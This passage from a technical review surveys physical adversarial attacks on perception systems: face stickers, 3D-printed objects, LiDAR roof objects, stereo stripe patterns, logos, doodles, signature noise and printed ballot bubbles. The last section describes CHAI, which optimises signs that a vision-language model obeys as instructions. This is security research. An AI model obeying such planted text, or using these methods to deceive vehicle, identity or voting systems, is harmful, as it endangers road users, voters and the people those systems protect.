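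Croce and colleagues also let the search change any 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, about 0.1% of the image, without requiring them to lie together. The search set each pixel to an extreme colour and, with up to 10,000 queries, raised ResNet-50's error rate to 95.8%. PatchAttack's textured patches had covered about 30 times as much of the image, though they left slightly fewer photographs correctly classified. Keeping the changed pixels together can therefore mean changing more of an image file, but a distant camera would average away isolated pixels.

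### Denoising and shape training

Yang and colleagues tested PatchAttack on a ResNet-152 with feature denoising, a defence that smooths the network's internal features and trains it on adversarial images. The defence worked fairly well against small changes to every pixel, with a 100-step white-box attack reducing accuracy only from 61.6% to 45.5%. Textured patches sized at 4% of the image reduced accuracy to 1.6%, using an average of 919 queries. Targeted attacks became harder but still succeeded 94.6% of the time, with patches covering 13.4% of the image.

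Plain coloured rectangles reduced the same network's accuracy to zero while covering only 0.48% of the image, less than a tenth of the area they had needed on the undefended ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference. The defence clearly didn't protect the network from patches, but the result doesn't prove that it made the network more fragile, because the two networks also differ in depth.

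The shape-trained network, which had learned from photographs with randomly replaced textures, did no better. Textured patches reduced its accuracy to 0.2%, from a clean accuracy that Yang and colleagues give as 77.7% in their text and 73.7% in a table. The attack used about as many queries and as much area as on an ordinary ResNet-50.

### A layout for one photograph

Yang and colleagues report no printed test, so their results show only how textured patches work in image files. The patches are spatially coherent, and a square 45 pixels wide is large enough for a camera to record, but spatial coherence is only part of what a patch needs to work in the physical world.

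The agent learns a layout for one fixed photograph. Its reward is not averaged over viewpoints, as it would be with expectation over transformation, and the method does not adjust the patches for the colours a printer can reproduce. The agent can put a patch anywhere in the picture, including on the sky or half on the object and half on a wall behind it, where the two halves would separate if the camera moved.

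An attacker would probably have to photograph the scene, run the search on that photograph, and then put up the patches by hand. Testing each layout physically would mean rearranging the scene nearly a thousand times. Small shifts might weaken the textures less than they weaken noise, since Gram matrices don't record exact positions, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Changing a patch's outline

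Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Shape Matters*, printed patches they had made for single photographs. Their attack is white-box and keeps the patch's position fixed, but changes its outline as well as its content.

They describe the outline by a centre point and a set of rays at equal angles. Joining the ends of the rays gives a polygon, and changing their lengths deforms it. The optimiser needs a gradient for each length, which a mask with a hard edge can't provide, so they use a very slightly soft one:

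M = (1 + tanh(100(1 − x))) / 2

x is a pixel's distance from the centre divided by the outline's distance from the centre in the same direction. At x = 0.98, just inside the outline, M is about 0.98, and at x = 1.02 it is about 0.02. The slope between these values shows whether lengthening a ray would help the attack. A penalty applies if the patch exceeds its area limit. Late in the process, the software makes the edge hard and adjusts the content to match.

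To isolate the effect of shape, Chen and colleagues made the patches plain white. White squares and circles covering 3% of the image fooled ResNet-152 on at most 3.3% of photographs. Deformed white patches fooled it on 23.6%, although they covered less area. Filling in the indentations more than doubled the area but cut the error rate to 5.0%. The deformed patches therefore didn't work by hiding more of the photograph.

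Shape mattered much less once the patches had optimised content. When patches could cover at most about 0.5% of the image, deformed patches fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2% of photographs, compared with 44–45% for squares and circles. At a 3% limit, deformed patches succeeded on 97.9% and the best fixed shape on 97.8%.

Chen and colleagues found that a network trained to rely on shape was more vulnerable to both deformed and square patches than one trained to balance shape and texture. With small deformed patches, its error rate rose by about 54 percentage points, compared with 44 for the balanced network. Square patches produced almost the same gap, with increases of 50 and 40 points. The results are therefore little evidence that the shape-trained network is more sensitive to a patch's outline, although the paper suggests that it is especially vulnerable to deformed patches.

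For the physical test, the researchers photographed 50 everyday objects, made and printed a patch for each, placed it next to the object and photographed the scene again. The classifier was wrong on 16% of the original photographs. With the patches, it was wrong on 60% from the front, and on 40% and 44% when the camera moved 30 degrees to either side. Two methods with fixed shapes produced error rates of 34% and 44% from the front.

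A patch made for one photograph can still work after printing if the camera returns to nearly the same place, but it loses much of its effect as the view changes. With 50 photographs, the lead over the better fixed-shape method is eight pictures. Plain white deformed patches gave an error rate of 30%, or seven more errors than with no patch.

### Placing an ordinary sticker

An attacker can avoid printing by using a real sticker and searching only for where to put it. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) tried this on face recognition in *Adversarial Sticker*. They searched for a position and rotation angle, and kept the sticker off the eyes and mouth so that it wouldn't interfere with checks that the camera is seeing a live person.

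First they tried one sticker at every permitted position on 1,000 photographs from each of two face collections. On more than 96% of the faces where the attack could succeed, the successful positions lay in clusters. Their search uses this pattern, starting with 120 random placements and improving them over at most 30 rounds. In each round, it generates some new candidates by combining existing placements and others by testing eight neighbouring positions around the best ones. They use a three-dimensional model of the face to bend the image of the sticker to match the skin beneath it.

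On image files, the search made three recognition models misidentify between 43% and 82% of faces, depending on the model, the sticker and the face collection. It took roughly 440 to 690 queries on average. Attempts to make a model recognise a face as a chosen other person succeeded 30% to 51% of the time, and the chosen person was always the one the model ranked second, which is the easiest target.

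Wei and colleagues then put real stickers on people's faces. In the best case, the attack succeeded in 98.46% of video frames as the person changed pose. The attack doesn't depend on exact colours or fine detail, so a printer's errors don't matter. The clusters also allow for some error in placing the sticker.

These results complicate the use of ordinary stickers as controls, because a well-placed ordinary sticker can itself be an attack. A fair control for a patterned patch has to match the patch in position as well as size.

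### Searching for position and pattern together

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, searched for a patch's pattern and position together. They had noticed that a pattern optimised near an eye tends to look like an eye, and one near an eyebrow like an eyebrow. When they moved a finished pattern around the face, it worked only near where they had optimised it. Choosing one before the other could therefore miss the best combination of pattern and position.

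In this attack, the agent chooses a position, a step size, and a weight for each of several surrogate models, which are face-recognition networks whose gradients the attacker can compute. It doesn't choose colours or textures. The software makes the pattern in 150 gradient steps on the weighted surrogates, then queries the target model once. The reward is the target model's score, without a logarithm.

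The table compares attacks that aim to make FaceNet, a face-recognition model, misidentify a person:

| Method | What it changes | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker search | Position | 48.8% | 408 |
| Gradient estimated from queries | Pattern | 65.8% | 1,972 |
| Alternating optimisation | Position and pattern in turn | 76.8% | 1,105 |
| PatchAttack | Position and texture | 94.5% | 1,204 |
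| Joint search | Position and pattern together | 96.7% | 11 |

The joint search succeeded only slightly more often than PatchAttack but used about a hundredth of the queries, 11 in all. Much of the computation moved to the surrogate models, where those 11 queries correspond to about 1,650 gradient steps across three networks. The query count still matters to an attacker whose target limits or logs requests. But the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of searching for pattern and position together, because the two methods also generate patterns differently.

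The attack also depends on suitable surrogates. With FaceNet as the only surrogate, it succeeded on at most 17% of faces against the other open-source models.

For the physical test, Wei and colleagues smoothed each pattern by shrinking it to half its size and enlarging it again, which worked better than a total variation penalty. They printed the patches on photo paper. In a digital test, shifting a patch by five pixels, a fifth of its shorter side, reduced the attack's success rate against FaceNet from 96.7% to 79.2%. People make such errors when they apply patches by hand. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) addresses this problem by randomly shifting, rotating and resizing stickers during optimisation.

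The researchers filmed people wearing the patches and counted the share of frames in which the attack worked. The figures below are for faces looking at the camera:

| Target | Misidentified | Recognised as the chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 100% | 83.3% |
| ArcFace34 | 75.3% | 65.1% |
| CosFace50 | 62.0% | 46.7% |
| A commercial service | 33.2% | 25.2% |

The physical tests included only attacks that had already succeeded on image files, so the physical rates can't be compared directly with the digital ones. As in the drive-by tests of stop signs, neighbouring frames aren't independent trials.

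A patch made for one face is less limited than a layout made for one photograph of a street, because the attacker always has that face and can look straight into the camera. Turning the head 45 degrees cut the share of frames in which FaceNet misidentified the wearer from 100% to 36.4%. A change of lighting hardly affected misidentification, but it reduced the rate at which FaceNet identified the wearer as the chosen person from 83.3% to 41.4%.

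## What changes when the perturbation is a three-dimensional object?

A flat patch looks narrower as the camera moves to one side. At an angle θ from straight ahead, its width in the image shrinks to about cos θ times its full width, or 71% at 45 degrees and 17% at 80 degrees. From behind, the camera can't see it at all. A solid object always shows the camera some part of its surface, so an attacker who controls the whole surface can try to make the model err from every side. But each view shows a different part, so the attacker has to design every part to cause the error.

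Computer graphics represents an object as a mesh, which is a set of points (vertices) joined into small triangles, and a texture, which is a flat image wrapped around the mesh. An attacker can alter either one alone, by recolouring the texture or by moving the vertices to change the shape. A camera records the effects of both changes, while LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, mostly records shape.

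### Optimising through a renderer

A renderer is software that draws an image of an object from its mesh and texture. The attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), as for a patch, but at each step the software renders the object from a random position, at a random distance and in random lighting, instead of pasting a flat pattern into a photograph. It then has to trace the gradient of the loss back through the renderer to the texture or the vertices. This takes a differentiable renderer, which can calculate how each image pixel would change if the texture or mesh changed. For colours, Athalye and colleagues use a simple formula. Once the pose and lighting are fixed,

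image = Mx + b

where x is the list of colour values in the texture, M is a matrix of how much each texture value contributes to each image pixel, and b is the background. If an image pixel is the average of four texture pixels, its row in M has four entries of 0.25. A slope of 0.8 at that image pixel then passes back a slope of 0.2 to each of the four.

Texture pixels on the far side of the object get zero gradient, so a single view can't improve them. Athalye and colleagues therefore averaged the loss over 40 views at each step. New poses were slow to compute, so they reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next. They also penalised visible changes to the object, measuring them in the rendered images rather than the flat texture because these are closer to what a person would see.

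Changing the shape is harder. Moving a vertex changes M itself, and a pixel at the object's outline can jump from object to background, which gives no useful gradient. The calculation is simpler for LiDAR, because each laser beam hits a single point. If the sensor is at the origin, the distance along a beam to a triangle is

t = (n · v) / (n · r)

where r is the direction of the beam, v is any corner of the triangle and n is the direction perpendicular to its surface. This distance changes smoothly as the corners move, until the beam slips off the edge of the object and hits whatever is behind it.

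### The printed turtle

In 2017 Athalye and colleagues tested this method in simulation on ten objects, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi. They made 20 textures for each object, each with a random target class, and rendered every texture from 100 random views. On average, the classifier chose the target in 83.4% of views and the correct class in 1.1%, down from 68.8% for the unaltered objects. For their flat pictures, the classifier had chosen the target 96.4% of the time, and the average colour difference per pixel was about one-hundredth as large.

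They then printed two of the objects on a colour 3D printer. The printer's colours varied from one print to the next, so during optimisation they randomly scaled each colour channel by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, and the overall brightness by 0.5 to 2. They walked around each printed object and took 100 photographs:

| Object and target | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
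| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

The turtle showed that a physical object can fool a classifier from many sides. It is much weaker evidence of how often such objects would work, since the results for the two prints differ by 23 percentage points. Athalye and colleagues also had access to the classifier's gradients, and they optimised the objects for a narrow range of camera distances, with the farthest only 20% greater than the nearest.

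### Clothing

A car body keeps its shape, so an attacker can render it in the same way as the turtle. Clothing bends and stretches as the wearer moves, and the optimisation has to include those changes too. One common model is the thin-plate spline, named after the way a thin sheet of metal bends. The attacker marks a grid of control points on a garment, photographs it in different poses, and fits the smoothest warp that carries each point to its new position:

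f(p) = a + Bp + Σᵢ wᵢ U(|p − cᵢ|), with U(r) = r² log r

Here p is a position on the flat pattern, f(p) is its position in the image, and the cᵢ are the control points. The term a + Bp shifts, rotates and stretches the whole pattern, and the sum adds local bending, with weights wᵢ that put every control point in the right place. The warp only moves colours, so the image still has the form Mx + b and the gradient passes through as before.

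A smooth warp can't represent a fold that hides part of the cloth. To model such a fold, the attacker needs a three-dimensional mesh of the garment and a simulation of how the cloth hangs, which take far more computation than a warp.

### Why attacks on LiDAR change the shape

A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing how long each laser pulse takes to return, and it combines these measurements into a point cloud, a set of positions in three dimensions. Ink can change how much light comes back but not how long it takes, so a printed pattern has little effect on the measured distances.

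Ink can still have some effect, because some detectors also use the strength of the returning light. Most attacks leave this out. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set it to zero throughout *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* and note that its values vary considerably between sensors.

LiDAR also has limited resolution, so at a distance it captures only the coarse structure of an object, as a camera does with a printed pattern. The rows of beams from the Velodyne HDL-64E, a common research sensor, are about 0.4 degrees apart, or 14 centimetres at 20 metres. At that distance, only three or four rows would hit an object half a metre tall, and most small bumps would fall between them.

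Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the detector in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. Apollo sorts the point cloud into a grid of cells seen from above and computes features for each cell, such as its highest point and its number of points. Moving a point slightly within a cell doesn't change the count, so the count's gradient is zero. Cao and colleagues replaced the count with a soft version that divides each point between neighbouring cells. In one dimension, a point 30% of the way from one cell's centre to the next adds 0.7 to the nearer cell and 0.3 to the other. They then sharpened the division to bring it closer to Apollo's real count.

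To keep the object smooth enough to print, they added a penalty on the movement of its vertices:

Σᵢ Σ_q ‖Δvᵢ − Δv_q‖² + β Σᵢ ‖Δvᵢ‖²

Δvᵢ is how far vertex i has moved, q runs over its neighbours, and β is a weight. The first term penalises differences in movement between neighbouring vertices, much as total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The second term keeps the object close to its original shape.

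Starting from a cube, the researchers tried to make the object itself undetectable at 45 combinations of position and orientation. They succeeded at 71% of these with a 50-centimetre object but only 51% with a 75-centimetre one. More beams hit the larger object. An evolutionary search that didn't need gradients succeeded at 62% with the smaller size and 36% with the larger, and it produced less smooth objects.

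For the physical test, they printed a full-size object optimised for many positions, put it on a road and drove past with a LiDAR-equipped car. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames, and missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18. The difference is large, but as in the drive-by tests of stop signs, the frames aren't independent. The attack also targeted single frames, whereas Apollo's tracker combines several.

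### Hiding a car with an object on its roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, used an object to hide the vehicle carrying it. They started with a flattened sphere of 162 vertices, about 1.4 metres across, and optimised one shape to work on any car. For each box that the detector proposed around the car, the loss was

−IoU · log(1 − s)

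where s is the detector's confidence and IoU (intersection over union) is the area that the proposed and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Lowering this loss suppresses confident, well-placed boxes first.

The researchers added simulated laser points to recorded street scans and did not test a printed object. The attack succeeded on 77.3% of vehicles against the detector PIXOR, 57.5% against PointPillars and 32.3% against PointRCNN. They compared the adversarial object with the original sphere on one version of PIXOR, and the sphere had little effect.

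An attack can count as a success here even if the detector still finds the car, because Tu and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected only if the IoU was above 0.7. On a car 4 metres long, a box of the right size placed 75 centimetres too far forward has an IoU of 0.68, so it would count as a miss.

Ordinary cargo hid cars too. The researchers put six common objects on the roof, then optimised each one by moving its vertices up to 3 centimetres. These are the success rates against PIXOR:

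| Object | Before optimisation | After optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Couch | 23.3% | 68.6% |
| Canoe | 26.9% | 59.5% |
| Cabinet | 20.7% | 54.1% |
| Table | 18.9% | 48.0% |
| Bike | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Chair | 14.1% | 23.3% |

The optimiser could also rotate each object freely and slide it up to 10 centimetres, so the small changes in shape may not explain the whole increase. The results before optimisation suggest that part of the weakness comes from training data with few cars carrying loads on their roofs. When Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs and then optimised a new object against it, the success rate fell from 77.3% to 14.4%.

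### Do the LiDAR results hold up?

Cheng and colleagues repeated Tu and colleagues' attack on five detectors in 2025 and compared it with a plain sphere and with their own method. They defined success as the percentage fall in average precision, so a detector that dropped from 80% to 60% would give a success rate of 25%. The table shows the results on recorded street scans, with boxes judged from above:

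| Detector | Plain sphere | Tu and colleagues' method | Cheng and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% | 12.2% | 23.3% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.5% | 23.9% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 2.3% | 14.0% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 3.3% | 7.8% |

The 12.2% for PointPillars is far below the 57.5% in the original paper. The difference in measures alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because average precision would normally fall by a similar proportion if more than half of the detected cars disappeared. The two teams also used different trained detectors and software to fit objects to roofs, and the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Cheng and colleagues tuned their own method for each detector but ran the older method with its original settings, which favours their method.

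On PV-RCNN, the plain sphere was a more effective attack than the older method's optimised object. When the researchers moved the objects to scans from a driving simulator, the sphere beat the older method on three of the five detectors. On PV-RCNN and SECOND, it also beat both versions of the researchers' own method. An optimised shape can lose its advantage over a plain shape of similar size when the setting changes.

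Optimisation still strengthened the attack in some simulated traffic. When a car cut into the lane ahead, PointPillars had an average precision of 0.61 with nothing on the car's roof, 0.58 with the sphere, 0.55 with the older method's object and 0.33 with one of the new objects.

Cheng and colleagues also printed an object and put it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR sensor. They say the attack transferred but give no success rate. They also say that results in the field are hard to reproduce because few researchers share their code and hardware differs between laboratories.

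*OBJVanish* (2025) reports that changing the attributes of a single object did not produce an attack that worked across LiDAR detectors, but combining several objects affected most of the detectors. Its method generates people together with objects, and the paper reports success in simulation and real-world tests. If that result holds up, the arrangement of several objects may matter more than the exact surface of one.

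### Stripes and stereo cameras

Ink can also distort measured distance when the sensor is a pair of cameras. According to *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a system with one camera has to recognise an object before it can estimate its distance, but a stereo system doesn't. It finds the same point in the left and right images and calculates

Z = fB / d

where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras, and d is the disparity, the number of pixels by which the point shifts between the two images. With f = 1,000 and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 30 pixels.

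Repeated stripes make it hard to find the matching point, because each stripe looks like its neighbours. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

where C is the cost of matching pixel x at disparity d, s is the spacing of the stripes in pixels, and n is any whole number. If s is 10 pixels, disparities of 20, 30 and 40 fit almost equally well, and they correspond to distances of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres.

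For a flat surface facing the cameras, the two formulas combine into

Z′ = Z · B / (B + nw)

where Z′ is the false distance and w is the spacing of the stripes on the surface. In this example w is 10 centimetres, so a match that is off by one stripe makes the surface seem either 25% closer or 50% farther away. The focal length cancels out, and the proportion is the same at any distance. A regular pattern can therefore keep producing the same relative error as a vehicle approaches, without any optimisation over viewpoints, provided that the system keeps choosing the wrong stripe.

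The University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that a team led by Sara Rampazzi, with two Japanese universities, had found this weakness across multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

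The 22 September 2026 announcement gives no error sizes or failure rates, so it shows that the effect can occur but not how often. The team is due to present the study in November at ACM CCS, a computer security conference.

Repetition doesn't always work on a small patch. *DepthVanish* reports that a patch with a simple repeated texture gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The patch's edges may have given the model enough information to find the right match. Separating the repeated textures with regular gaps, in a grid, made the attack much more effective. The University of Florida's announcement says a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but doesn't give the size or design needed for a direct comparison.

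*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) also focuses on a patch's layout, such as repeated blocks and gaps, instead of optimising every pixel. In its physical test, a ground vehicle with cameras 0.3 metres apart approached two patches, from 10 metres away to 2 metres, and recorded about 144 pairs of images. The vehicle had no LiDAR, so the researchers estimated the correct disparities from the images, which makes the reference distances less reliable than independent measurements.

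### A pattern over a whole vehicle

In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale*, Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) applied the turtle's approach to stereo vision, optimising a texture for the surface of a vehicle so that it would work from many viewpoints. Their renderer draws the vehicle once for each camera and keeps the two images aligned, because a texture trained with the wrong disparity would not be optimised for real stereo cameras. They designed the texture to make the vehicle's estimated depth blend into the background, so that the system no longer separates the two.

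The researchers tested the texture in simulation and on real stereo images. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that it worked under different lighting, weather and viewpoints, and that it made a complete driving system miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. An attacker would need to cover the vehicle with the texture, whereas the University of Florida team needed only a projector.

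## Can a signature, a watermark or a written sign act as the perturbation?

A texture for a whole vehicle gives an attacker thousands of colours to adjust. A logo, a pen stroke or a written sign gives the attacker far less to adjust because it must stay recognisable. For example, someone who adds a university's logo to a photograph can choose its position and transparency but can't redraw it. This limits how far the attacker can optimise the mark, but it also leaves fewer details that poor printing or an unsteady hand could spoil.

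### Placing an ordinary logo

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, attacked image classifiers with university logos, conference logos and short lines of coloured text. Their software blends the mark into the photograph:

G = (αW + (255 − α)H) / 255

H is a pixel's value in the photograph, W is the logo's value at that point, and α is the logo's opacity on a scale of 0 to 255. α stayed between 100 and 200, so the logo contributed between 39% and 78% of each pixel it covered. The attacker sets only the logo's opacity and the two coordinates of its position.

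The attack is black-box and untargeted. Its search method, Basin Hopping Evolution, keeps a group of candidate settings and repeats three steps for each one:

1. Look for a nearby setting that lowers the probability of the true class, then jump at random and look again, so that the search doesn't stop at the first small improvement.
2. Build a new candidate by taking each of the three numbers from either the improved setting or the original one.
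3. Keep the new candidate if the classifier gives the true class no more probability than before.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, university logos that filled about 44% of the image fooled five classifiers 97% of the time on average, and those that filled about 6% did so 69% of the time. The conference logos were wide and short, so at the smallest setting they covered 2–3% of the image, but they still fooled the classifiers 60% of the time.

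A logo that covers nearly half of a photograph could cause errors wherever it is placed, but Jia and colleagues give no success rate for the same logos at random positions. They compared positions found by search with ordinary ones on 30 photographs, but measured how much the logo disturbed the network's internal features, not how often the network made errors.

The logos withstood compression well, as expected of large, even shapes. After JPEG compression, about 92% of the attacks with a small Carnegie Mellon logo apparently still fooled ResNet-101, compared with 13% of attacks that used fine noise.

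All of these tests used image files, which suits one use the researchers propose. People who post photographs online often add a visible watermark, and a well-placed one could also stop software from recognising the picture. The owner edits the file directly, so no camera has to capture the mark.

### Strokes that people can redraw

A pen stroke leaves more freedom than a logo. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) describes attacks made of Bézier curves, the smooth curves that drawing software uses. The version that worked best has three control points per curve:

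B(t) = (1 − t)² P₀ + 2t(1 − t) P₁ + t² P₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ to P₂, bending towards P₁. The six coordinates of these three points therefore determine the whole curve. The paper calls the attack deployable, partly because a curve described by so few numbers can take many shapes and is easy to divide into shorter curves.

Nara and Matsui (2023), in *Adversarial Doodles*, tested whether people could copy such curves by hand. The black lines are 1.5 pixels wide and have four control points each, so a doodle of three curves has 24 coordinates. The attack is white-box and untargeted. During optimisation, the software slightly shifts, rotates or stretches the doodle at random while the photograph stays still, which imitates a careless copy. Once the doodle fools the classifier under ten such changes, the software also starts to reduce the inked area. Doing both from the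 start often failed.

The researchers attacked two classifiers trained on images of 101 kinds of object, using 400 correctly classified photographs for each. Twenty people then redrew the doodles that had fooled the classifiers. The table shows how many photographs each classifier got wrong.

| Classifier | Curves | Computer's doodle | Redrawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 |
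| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 |

With three curves on ResNet-50, 84% of the successful doodles still worked after being copied, or 52% of the original 400. Pixel noise couldn't pass this test because nobody could copy it. But Nara and Matsui didn't compare the doodles with arbitrary scribbles, so some of the errors may come from lines that simply hid something important. In one photograph of a crab, a heat map suggested that the doodle had covered the part the network relied on. The network then relied on a leg and classified the image as "ant".

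Some doodles were simple enough to describe in words. Three small circles made a classifier label a helicopter as an aeroplane. The researchers drew circles on other helicopter photographs with the same result, but they show only examples and give no success rate. Doodles made for one classifier fooled the other less than 30% of the time.

The volunteers drew in image editors on computers and tablets, so the doodles were never photographed. A thin line would be hard to photograph from far away. On a stop sign 76 centimetres wide that filled a 224-pixel image, a line of 1.5 pixels would be a stroke about 5 millimetres wide. If the sign spanned only 30 pixels, the stroke would cover a fifth of a pixel's width, and the camera would record a faint grey line instead of a black one.

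### Ink darkens paper but doesn't lighten it

Ordinary ink drawn or printed on a surface can darken it but not lighten it, so every entry of the perturbation δ to the pixel values must be zero or negative. Opaque white paint or a sticker can lighten the surface, but neither is very practical on a signed cheque.

On a mid-grey surface, a digital attack would typically lighten about as many pixels as it darkens. Ink can only darken, so about half of those changes are impossible. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker can make up for this by doubling the remaining changes from ε to 2ε. This raises the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the average size of the change across all pixels, by 41%, from ε to √(½ · (2ε)²), or 1.41ε.

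Hafemann, Sabourin and Oliveira (2019), in *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification*, tried this constraint in early digital experiments and found that it raised the RMSE by 50%. Unlike a grey surface, the paper around a signature's strokes is already white, so even software can't lighten it further. The constraint therefore mainly stops the attacker from fading the strokes, which suggests that fading them is a valuable part of the digital attack.

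In this study the signature is the input, and the perturbation is noise added to it. The system has a separate classifier for each writer, trained on five of that writer's genuine signatures and on signatures from other people. An attacker may want the classifier to reject a genuine signature, for example to disown a cheque later, or to accept a forgery. A "random forgery" is another person's signature, while a "skilled forgery" imitates the genuine one.

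The table shows success rates for a version of the system that uses a neural network to extract features. The fast gradient attack takes a single step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack takes many steps to search for the least noise that works.

| What the attacker lacks | Genuine rejected, fast gradient | Genuine rejected, Carlini–Wagner | Random forgery accepted, Carlini–Wagner | Skilled forgery accepted, Carlini–Wagner |
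|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| The training signatures | 98% | 92% | 75% | 83% |
| The training signatures and the network | 64% | 9% | 0% | 2% |

Getting a forgery accepted was harder than getting a genuine signature rejected. When the attacker had full knowledge of the system, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed noise with an RMSE of about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale to get a genuine signature rejected, and about 6.6 to get a random forgery accepted. When the attacker didn't have access to the network, the attack almost never got a forgery accepted.

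These results come only from digital images. A printed attack would also have to survive the system's normal cleaning step, which turns everything fainter than a threshold white. The main tests added the noise after this step. When Hafemann and colleagues cleaned the attacked images again, the Carlini–Wagner attack got only 22% of genuine signatures rejected, down from 100%, and its success with random forgeries fell to zero. The fast gradient attack still got 86% of genuine signatures rejected. An attacker who knew the threshold could make every mark dark enough to survive cleaning, but people would notice those marks more easily.

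### Printed ballots

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, printed their attack and scanned it. Many voting machines in the United States scan paper ballots and decide whether the voter has filled in the small oval, or bubble, beside each name. The researchers considered a dishonest or hacked printing company that prints faint noise inside one candidate's bubble. The bubble looks empty to the voter, but the classifier counts it as filled.

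The attacker designs the whole printed bubble, so white paper is the lightest value available. Grey is harder to print because a laser printer has only black toner and imitates grey with patterns of dots. The printer in this study placed 1,200 dots per inch, and the scanner recorded 200 pixels per inch, so each pixel covered 6 × 6 = 36 dots. If each dot is either black or white, a pixel can have at most 37 levels of grey, about 7 apart on the 0–255 scale. Noise of 4 is therefore smaller than one step between levels, while noise of 16 spans about two.

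The attack failed at first because some classifiers were so confident that the computer rounded the wrong class's probability to exactly zero, and the gradient vanished with it. Mahmood and colleagues solved this by using the difference between the two raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities.

They then printed 500 blank bubbles for each test, scanned the pages, aligned the images, and ran them through a network trained to remove printing noise. The table gives the share that each classifier still recognised as blank. The numbers in the headings are noise budgets on the 0–255 scale. The researchers judged noise of 16 unnoticeable on paper.

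| Classifier | Image files, noise 16 | Printed, no noise | Printed, noise 8 | Printed, noise 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0% | 84.8% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| Twins (transformer) | 0% | 100% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 0% | 100% | 97.4% | 13.6% |

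As image files, the attacked bubbles fooled all six classifiers every time. After printing, only two classifiers still misclassified most of them. One was the support vector machine, a simple linear classifier that had already counted 15% of clean printed bubbles as filled, so it would be unsuitable for counting votes even without an attack. The other was CaiT, the attack's clearest success because it made no errors on clean prints. Twins misclassified about 16% of the bubbles whether the noise level was 4 or 64, so it is doubtful that the strength of the adversarial pattern caused the errors.

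The noise was confined to a small area but had no coherent shape. Other conditions favored the attack, since the paper lay flat in a scanner and software realigned every bubble in its frame. Even so, the printer's dots defeated the attack on two of the six classifiers and nearly defeated it on a third.

An election attack doesn't need a high success rate. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a margin of two points in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Their starting vote shares don't add up to 100%, but the conclusion holds with shares of 45% and 43%. If every ballot carries the attack and it works on 10% of them, the trailing candidate gains 1.2 points from blank ballots. Some of the leader's voters will also appear to have chosen both candidates, and if 30% of those voters submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points. The trailing candidate then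 wins by about half a point. The researchers chose their classifiers to cover a range of designs, and no voting machine is known to use them.

### Signs that a model reads

Stickers on a stop sign fool a classifier through their pattern, whatever they look like to a person. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, can also read words in the scene, so their meaning may influence it. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) optimised signs that such a model treats as instructions.

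The attack is black-box, but the attacker has to know the instructions that the robot's designers gave the model. It has two stages:

1. A language model proposes short commands. The software puts each one on a plain sign in several images, queries the target model, and reports the results to the language model, which proposes another. This produces a list of about ten phrases.
2. A second search chooses the phrase and the colours together. It draws random combinations, keeps those that work on the most images, and draws the next round mostly from similar ones.

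For most tasks the attacker therefore controls one choice from a short list and six colour values, three for the letters and three for the background. Scoring each sign on several images plays the same role as expectation over transformation. A sign optimised for a single view of a landing site succeeded 84% of the time on that view but 48% on new ones. A sign optimised over several views succeeded 73% of the time on those views and 71% on new ones.

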